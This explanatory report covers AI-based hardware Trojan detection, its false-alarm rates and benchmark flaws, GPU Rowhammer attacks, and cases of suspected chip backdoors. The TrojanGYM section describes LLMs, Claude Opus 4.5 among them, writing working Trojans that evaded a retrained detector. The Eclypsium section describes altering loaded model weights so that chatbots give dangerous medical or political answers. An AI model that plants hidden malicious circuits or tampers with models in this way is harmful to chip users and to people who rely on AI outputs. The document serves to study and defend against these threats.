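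Before LLMs, most AI detectors learned from circuit features. Software might count the gates that feed each wire in a netlist, or measure the wire's distance to the nearest storage element or pin, and a classifier would learn which combinations are typical of Trojans. One influential detector used five such features and caught 82.6% of the Trojan parts in Trust-Hub circuits. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) calculates from the published results that the detector also wrongly flagged about half of the clean parts, and that about 95% of its alarms were false.

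Newer detectors use graph neural networks, which treat the circuit as a network of connected parts and learn their own features. Xiao and colleagues argue that converting code to a graph still loses meaning, since one line of RTL code can become thousands of gates. A 2026 note from Wisconsin's WISCAD group, *New paper on transformer-based Hardware Trojan detection*, gives a related reason for reading netlists as text, which is that nobody has to choose the features by hand.

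### What the detectors scored

The Missouri team tested PEARL with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2 on Trust-Hub and another standard set of circuits. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97% accuracy and DeepSeek-V2 about 91%. Accuracy is the share of all circuits, clean and infected, that a model classifies correctly, although TechRadar calls the 97% a success rate at finding Trojans. On a test set that is half clean and half infected, a detector could reach 97% accuracy by missing 6% of the Trojans and raising no false alarms, or by catching every Trojan and flagging 6% of the clean circuits.

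Zhang and colleagues report that, on Trust-Hub netlists, BERT-HIT correctly identified an average of 94.9% of the infected items and 96.6% of the clean ones, so its false alarm rate was 3.4%. If these rates apply to individual gates, as is common for netlist detectors, BERT-HIT would produce about 51,000 false alarms on the 1.5-million-cell accelerator that Li and colleagues used.

Xiao and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 4,407 circuits. They took about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write four infected versions of each, then set aside a fifth of the collection for testing. The best versions of their detector caught 99% of the infected circuits, and 99% of their alarms were correct. Because only about 20% of the test circuits were clean, the few false alarms work out to about 4% of the clean circuits. GPT-4o with a plain prompt had a similar false alarm rate and caught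 94% of the Trojans. The smaller GPT-4o mini caught 85%, with a false alarm rate of about 7%.

The two graph-based detectors in the same test did much worse. TrojanSAINT's accuracy was 80%, about what a program would get by calling every circuit infected, and GNN4TJ's was 27%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both. TrojanSAINT couldn't process 21% of the circuits and GNN4TJ couldn't process 14%, partly because the files lacked the smaller blocks that the designs referred to. TrojanSAINT also judges individual gates, and the researchers counted a whole circuit as flagged if it flagged even one gate.

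*Hardware Trojan Detection in Open-source Hardware Designs using Machine Learning*, by Hayashi and Ruggiero at the University of São Paulo, compares prompted LLMs with much simpler programs on 3,808 examples, half clean and half infected. Llama 3.3, with a checklist in its prompt, caught 99.58% of the Trojans, but its accuracy was only 70.14%, which means it wrongly flagged about 59% of the clean designs. When the prompt told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 98.84% and wrongly flagged 37.5%. A decision tree that only counted the words in each file caught 95.12% of the Trojans but wrongly flagged fewer than one clean design in 1,000.

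Hayashi and Ruggiero defend the settings that raise many alarms, arguing that a missed Trojan can end up in manufactured chips. Whether that justifies so many false alarms depends on how rare Trojans are.

### Thirty-one alarms for one Trojan

Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, one of them infected, and a detector catches 97% of Trojans and wrongly flags 3% of clean blocks. It will flag about 30 of the 999 clean blocks (999 × 0.03) and will very probably flag the infected one. The engineers get about 31 alarms, of which about one is real. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

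0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 29.97) ≈ 3%

Raising the detector's catch rate would barely help, because even if it caught every Trojan, there would still be about 31 alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.3% would leave only about four.

The table applies the published results to the same 1,000 blocks. Most of the false alarm rates are calculated from the researchers' reported accuracy, precision and catch rates.

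| Detector | Trojans caught | Clean designs flagged | Alarms in 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 97% | 3% | 31 |
| Fine-tuned LLM with classifier (Xiao and colleagues) | 99% | about 4% | about 40 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt (Xiao and colleagues) | 94% | about 4% | about 40 |
| Llama 3.3 as security analyst (Hayashi and Ruggiero) | 98.8% | 37.5% | 376 |
| Llama 3.3 with checklist (Hayashi and Ruggiero) | 99.6% | 59% | 593 |
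| Word counts with decision tree (Hayashi and Ruggiero) | 95.1% | 0.08% | 2 |

A detector that raises 31 alarms is still useful, because reading 31 blocks closely is far less work than reading 1,000. It would be a good first filter if a slower, more reliable method, such as formal proof, could then clear most of the false alarms. But nearly all chips presumably contain no Trojan. Engineers would get about 30 false alarms on each Trojan-free chip, and after a few chips they might stop taking the alarms seriously.

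The best result in the table is the hardest to believe, because a program that counts words without analyzing what a circuit does beat an LLM by a wide margin.

### Weaknesses in the test circuits

One possible explanation is that the word counter learned the style of the Trojans. LLMs wrote many of the infected designs in the São Paulo collection, including ten Trojans for each of 29 clean blocks. Hayashi and Ruggiero removed comments and giveaway words such as "trojan" and "payload", but LLM-written additions may still share other patterns, such as the kinds of registers they add. The researchers also balanced the collection by oversampling, which usually means repeating examples of the rarer class. If copies of one file were in both the training and the test data, the score would be too high. A Trojan that a human attacker wrote in the style of the surrounding code might be much harder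 for such a program to spot.

Xiao and colleagues also removed comments and replaced revealing variable names. But GPT-4.1 wrote all their Trojans too, and each clean design has four infected versions that are nearly identical to it. They don't say whether they kept all versions of a design together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, they trained their classifier on near-copies of most test circuits.

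This kind of overlap affects scores. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) reports that two standard classifiers, tested on 16 Trust-Hub netlists, scored worse on a circuit when the researchers withheld every version of it from training. BERT-HIT was tested on the same public collection, but the size of its drop may be different because the two classifiers used circuit features.

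GNN4TJ, one of the graph-based detectors, caught a much smaller share of Trojans on unfamiliar circuits. Faruque and colleagues list its published detection rate as 97%, but it caught 20% in the test by Xiao and colleagues.

A general-purpose LLM may have seen a benchmark, answers included, in its training data. Trust-Hub has been online for years, so such exposure could have inflated PEARL's 97%. Faruque and colleagues tried to rule this out by using 14 infected circuits that went online after the training cut-off of the models they tested. They also had an LLM rewrite each circuit with meaningless variable names, redundant logic and a different structure, without changing what it did. Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 14 Trojans both before and after the rewriting. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each found 14 before and 12 after, and Llama 3.1's false alarms rose from four to six.

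Gemini's result is good evidence that an LLM can do more than recall a known answer, but weak evidence of a perfect catch rate, because a detector that catches only 81% of Trojans would still find all 14 about one time in 20. The test also included no clean circuits. Faruque and colleagues reply that most lines in an infected circuit are clean, so the test still shows whether the model can tell clean lines from Trojan lines. That is a fair answer for individual lines, but it doesn't show how often the model would flag a clean circuit. In their 2026 journal version, Faruque and colleagues list the small sample among the earlier version's limitations.

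These circuits are all small. The three designs behind the 14 Trojans have 52, 430 and 768 lines of code, and the test circuits of Xiao and colleagues average about 113 lines. The code for a whole chip is far too long for a single prompt. Faruque and colleagues suggest splitting large designs into parts, but a model that receives one part at a time misses how the parts connect. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that current LLM methods capture little about the connections across a whole system or about which suppliers' parts should trust each other. Hayashi and Ruggiero tried to make their tests more realistic by adding processors, cryptocurrency hardware and post-quantum encryption circuits, which brought their total to 13 categories. They count between one and seven categories in the earlier studies they compare.

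The models in these tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are several generations behind the best models of December 2026. Newer models might well catch more Trojans and raise fewer false alarms, but they would probably also be better at planting Trojans.

### How often AI-planted Trojans get past detectors

A planted Trojan succeeds only if the altered design still works normally and the detector misses the change. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *TrojanGYM*. They asked four LLMs to add four types of Trojan to a memory, an encryption circuit, a UART and a small processor, for a total of 64 combinations, and allowed several attempts at each.

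About 40% of the final designs either failed to compile or failed their normal tests. Another 36% worked and got past the detector. The remaining quarter or so worked, but the detector caught them. The researchers report a 64% detection rate, but they count the broken designs as detected. About 60% of the working designs got past the detector.

Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 12 working designs out of 16, and the detector missed 11 of them. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 each got four out of 16 past the detector, and none succeeded on the processor. The researchers used GPT-4 because they expected the newer GPT-5 to refuse, so safety training does hinder this use to some extent. The survey of chiplets and LLMs gives an evasion rate of 83% for this study, but the study gives 68.75% for Claude and 36% overall.

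The detector was a graph neural network that the researchers had retrained on 884 clean and 3,536 infected designs. An earlier study had claimed that LLM-written Trojans evaded detection 100% of the time. Sreekumar and colleagues object that the detector in that study had not been retrained on such Trojans, so the result mostly reflected how the circuits differed from its training data. The original GNN4TJ caught none of 14 Trojans from the earlier study, while the retrained version caught seven. But the retrained version combines four models and raises an alarm if any one of them does, which tends to increase false alarms, and the researchers give no false alarm rate for it.

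Those 14 Trojans appear to be the same ones Faruque and colleagues tested, since both sets come from the same collection and have the same mix of types. If so, Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 14 just by reading the code, while the retrained graph detector found half. A Trojan that gets past one kind of detector may therefore be easy for another to find. Sreekumar and colleagues didn't try an LLM-based detector or formal proof on their new Trojans, so the 36% doesn't measure how many would get past a design firm that uses several methods. A firm would also run many more tests than the ones these designs passed.

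### Agents that look for accidental flaws

Researchers are also building agents to find ordinary design mistakes. In a system called MARVEL, one agent directs several others, each with its own tools, as they search RTL code for known types of weakness. Its developers tested it on an OpenTitan-based design from a HackTheSilicon contest. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes agents that examine both the RTL code of a security chip and its firmware, or built-in software. Some flaws depend on both, for example when the firmware should lock a setting at one stage of start-up but doesn't. The agents also try to reproduce each flaw, since one they can demonstrate is probably not a false alarm.

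False alarms are also a serious problem here. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), an LLM recognised many known types of weakness but also reported flaws in circuits that had none, because it mistook intended behaviour for a security hole. In two other cases, it found the real flaw but could not repair it after several attempts.

In the contest experiment by Rostami and colleagues, only about 15% of reports on fully rewritten code were correct, so an engineer would have to check roughly six or seven to find one real flaw. Rewriting just 10% of the code cut the share of correct reports roughly in half. In a commercial design with fewer flaws than a contest version, a larger share of the reports would probably be false.

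*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) proposes dividing the work between LLMs and conventional design tools. An engineer first narrows the search to the parts of the chip that matter for security. GPT-4o then searches those parts for specific types of weakness and, for each suspected flaw, writes a property that the circuit should have. The design tools then check whether the property holds. This gets around the main weakness of formal proof, which is that someone has to think of the right property, and it means that suspected flaws are checked independently of the LLM. But the LLM still has to write the property correctly, because the tools will report a flaw in a sound design if the property is too strict and pass a faulty design if it is too loose.

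## Flaws and suspected Trojans in real chips

The detectors described so far worked on design files, many of which researchers had altered for the test. People have found many accidental flaws and some undocumented functions in commercial chips, but apparently no one has publicly confirmed a malicious Trojan in one.

News reports often use "backdoor" for accidental flaws, undocumented functions and malicious changes. An undocumented function is something the maker included, often for testing, but left out of the manual. An investigator needs evidence of intent to prove that a change was malicious, and the circuit alone seldom provides it.

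### A memory flaw in Nvidia's graphics processors

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and researchers at the University of Toronto found an accidental flaw in one of them. According to University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the researchers were Gururaj Saileshwar, an assistant professor, Chris (Shaopeng) Lin, a PhD student, and Joyce Qu, an undergraduate. They showed that a program running on a GPU can change data in memory it has no permission to write to. This is possible because memory cells are packed so tightly that very heavy use of one row can disturb the charge in the rows next to it. Engineers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for about a decade.

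The affected card was Nvidia's A6000, according to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that flipping a single bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Random guessing would score the same on a test with 1,000 possible answers.

One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits set the scale of the number. If the weight is 0.5 and the highest of those five bits flips, the weight becomes

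0.5 × 2¹⁶ = 32,768

A weight that large can swamp everything the model adds it to. The Toronto researchers warn of "catastrophic brain damage" to the model.

The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so the flaw mainly matters where several customers share one. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. The researchers found that this slowed the A6000 by up to 10% and reduced its available memory by about 6%. The setting already existed and blocks the attack they demonstrated, so Osborne's statement that no software patch can fix the flaw is true only of the memory cells themselves. A model that suddenly gets nearly everything wrong is easy to notice, so the flaw is more useful for sabotage than for a hidden attack.

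Saileshwar's group has since won three international awards for its GPU security work, according to *UTM's Gururaj Saileshwar and Team Win Three International Awards* (University of Toronto Mississauga).

### Tampering with a model after it has loaded

Later research aimed at changes that users wouldn't notice. On 29 October 2026, CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported on a demonstration by Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security. Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration.

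The fullest account of the results, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), is in Chinese. In one demonstration, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and users see no sign of it.

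The attacker tampers with the firmware and software of the computer that runs the model, as Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. Despite CNN's headline, the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the AI chip. The easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium on an "integrity gap". An operator may verify the model's files before loading them, but a program with enough privileges can change the copy in memory afterwards.

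The attacker therefore needs deep control of the machine first, and anyone with that much control can already do a lot of harm. The research adds that the harm can be subtle. For example, a model that writes software could otherwise work normally but choose unsafe components slightly more often.

According to one report, Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Eclypsium says the problem isn't specific to Nvidia. Both positions can be true, because these protections only help on machines where the operator has turned them on.

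Better checking of chip designs, which Alcorn's contest was apparently about, would have stopped neither of Eclypsium's demonstrations.

### The ProASIC3 "backdoor"

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip with military customers. They found hidden functions in the silicon and extracted the key that unlocked them. They wrote that an attacker with that key could disable the chip's security, read the customer's design or permanently damage the device.

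Microsemi, which had bought the chip's designer, Actel, replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass a customer's security. It said the chip had an internal test facility, which was disabled in every device it shipped. On a chip programmed by a customer, only that customer's passcode would open the facility. Customers could also choose a setting that blocked all passcodes.

Both accounts include a test function, but they differ on whether an outsider could use it. Some news outlets blamed China, but the researchers had presented no evidence of that, and other security specialists thought a leftover debugging feature was much more likely. The ProASIC3 case belongs among the undocumented functions. The function was a serious security problem if the researchers were right about the key, but nobody has shown that anyone added it to harm customers.

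An undocumented function can be dangerous even if its designers meant no harm. In December 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that spyware on its employees' iPhones had used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to get past memory protection. Kaspersky's researchers guessed that the feature was for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. Apple blocked access to it with a software update. This case is stronger evidence of harm than the ProASIC3 one, because attackers were already using the feature.

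### The Supermicro report

The most famous allegation of malicious hardware came in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips during manufacture to server circuit boards from Supermicro, an American company. Bloomberg said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards and announced in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, which relied largely on anonymous sources. It published a second, broader article in February 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

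No one has publicly produced one of the altered boards. Their absence is strong evidence against the story, because physical implants on thousands of servers should have left at least one board that someone could photograph and test. It doesn't rule out a smaller operation, or one that investigators kept secret.

Bloomberg alleged that an extra part had been soldered to a board, which would not be the kind of Trojan the contests involve even if the report was right. Checking the RTL code or layout of the board's other chips would not have revealed the part.

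### Comparing a chip with its layout

A company that suspects its factory of tampering can open up a finished chip and compare it with the layout it sent. Walendy, e7p and Becker write in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that the industry knows these techniques fairly well but that comprehensive public case studies are lacking. They and their colleagues published one in 2023, "Red Team vs. Blue Team".

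The researchers used four chips that one of them, Thorben Moos, had designed during a PhD and had manufactured. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing process, from 90 nanometres down to 28. The red team couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos made 40 small changes to their layouts instead. The blue team would see the same mismatch between chip and layout whichever of the two had changed. The study's abstract calls the layout changes "surrogates" for Trojans (IACR, 2022).

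The blue team didn't know what or where the changes were. They removed material from the chips with chemicals and mechanical tools, took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope, and lined the pictures up with the layouts. Software then compared the pictures with the layouts cell by cell. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

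The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 3,000. That is far lower than the rates of most AI detectors that analyze design files. There were still about 14 false alarms for every real change, but 500 images are few enough for a person to check.

The method has two limits that better pictures would not remove. It destroys the chip, so a company can only check samples. One sample may be enough if the attacker altered the masks, because every chip made from them has the same change. But if the attacker altered only 1% of the chips, a sample of ten would have less than a 10% chance of including an altered one. The comparison also can't reveal a Trojan written into the RTL code, because the layout and the chip would both contain it.

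### Cells that look the same

The Bochum researchers hoped that better pictures or machine learning would catch the three changes they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues, including Moos and two others from the original team, used the same pictures to test whether the pictures or the cells themselves were the problem.

They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. To reduce the effect of dirt and blur, they combined 50 examples of each type. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different things. The similarity score is the share of vias in the two cells that match, so 12 matches out of 16 give a score of 0.75, and identical patterns score 1.

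| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with identical patterns | Changes missed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |

Most of the pairs that look identical have opposite functions, such as a buffer and an inverter. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that sharper pictures of this kind won't solve the problem, and they expect it to get worse in newer processes. The conclusion is well supported, but the prediction is a reasonable guess from a single set of 28-nanometre cells. Today's most advanced chips are many generations newer.

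Their new detection method found all 40 of the 2023 changes, though with more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. But the original red team had not tried to pick replacements that resembled the originals. Someone who swapped cells with identical patterns would nearly always evade both the old method and the new one.

To show what such an attacker could do, the researchers designed two versions of a small open-source processor and swapped three cells in one and two in the other. Both processors then treated every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys. These Trojans had no trigger, and a test that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed them. A Trojan with a trigger would need more swaps. The researchers did not have the altered processors manufactured and used existing pictures of the same cells instead.

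To defend against this, the designer tells the design tools not to use the nine types of cell that make up the identical pairs. An attacker can still insert one of those cells, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces. On the 28-nanometre processor, the restriction increased the area by only 0.013% and the power by 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues recommend it as standard practice for high-security chips, together with tighter control over who can access the layout file.

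### Are Trojans rare, or just rarely found?

Research on hardware Trojans goes back about two decades, and the lack of a confirmed case can be read in two ways.

A sceptic could argue that the threat is overstated because attackers have easier options. Planting a Trojan requires access to the design or the factory months before the chip ships, and the attacker can't correct a mistake afterwards. A factory caught planting one could lose most of its customers. Accidental flaws are plentiful, and Eclypsium's demonstrations needed only control of the software and firmware around the chip. Intelligence agencies can also tamper with hardware after it leaves the factory. An NSA document that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 describes staff intercepting network equipment in the post and installing implants before sending it on.

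The opposing view is that almost nobody is looking for Trojans. Carleo-Evangelist describes them as "almost undetectable", and Osborne argues that the chips that run AI are largely unaudited. Inspection is slow and expensive, destroys the chip, and requires a layout that outsiders rarely have. A company or government that found a Trojan might well keep it secret. The ProASIC3 dispute also shows that people can find a suspicious function and still disagree about its purpose.

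The lack of cases is stronger evidence the more chips people have checked. If one commercial chip design in 1,000 contained a Trojan, someone who inspected 100 designs perfectly would still have about a 90% chance of finding none (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A rate that high would become implausible only after about 3,000 clean results, or about 6,000 if inspectors missed half the Trojans. The 2023 study covered four chips, all the researchers' own. Companies take rivals' chips apart for commercial reasons, but they usually aren't looking for Trojans and don't have the original layout.

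The public record is therefore weak evidence against rare, targeted Trojans, but better evidence against widely used ones, which would probably have been discovered through their effects, as the Apple feature was. The sceptics' argument about cost seems stronger than their argument from the lack of known cases, though the cost argument could weaken if AI makes Trojans much easier to write.

A large blind audit would do the most to settle the question. Independent laboratories would buy chips on the open market, and the makers would supply the layouts under confidentiality agreements. The organisers would mix in some chips with known changes to measure how many the laboratories miss, and would publish all the results. Thousands of clean results and a low miss rate would favour the sceptics, at least on tampering in factories. Finding Trojans added at the design stage would require a separate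 audit of the RTL code, with records of who wrote each part.

A single confirmed case would show that the threat is real but not how common it is. Convincing confirmation would require several laboratories to find the same circuit in different samples and show what it does. It would also require evidence of intent, such as a confession, a court case, or design records showing that someone had secretly added the circuit.

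Researchers at the University at Albany's planned Chip Forensics Institute intend to manufacture clean and corrupted chips, take them apart, and test whether AI can tell the difference. The tests would measure how well AI detects corruption in real chips, but not how many corrupted chips are in use. Sanjay Goel, one of the people behind the plan, argues that the suspicion is harmful "even if there are no trojans out there". Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day Bloomberg's article appeared, which supports his argument.
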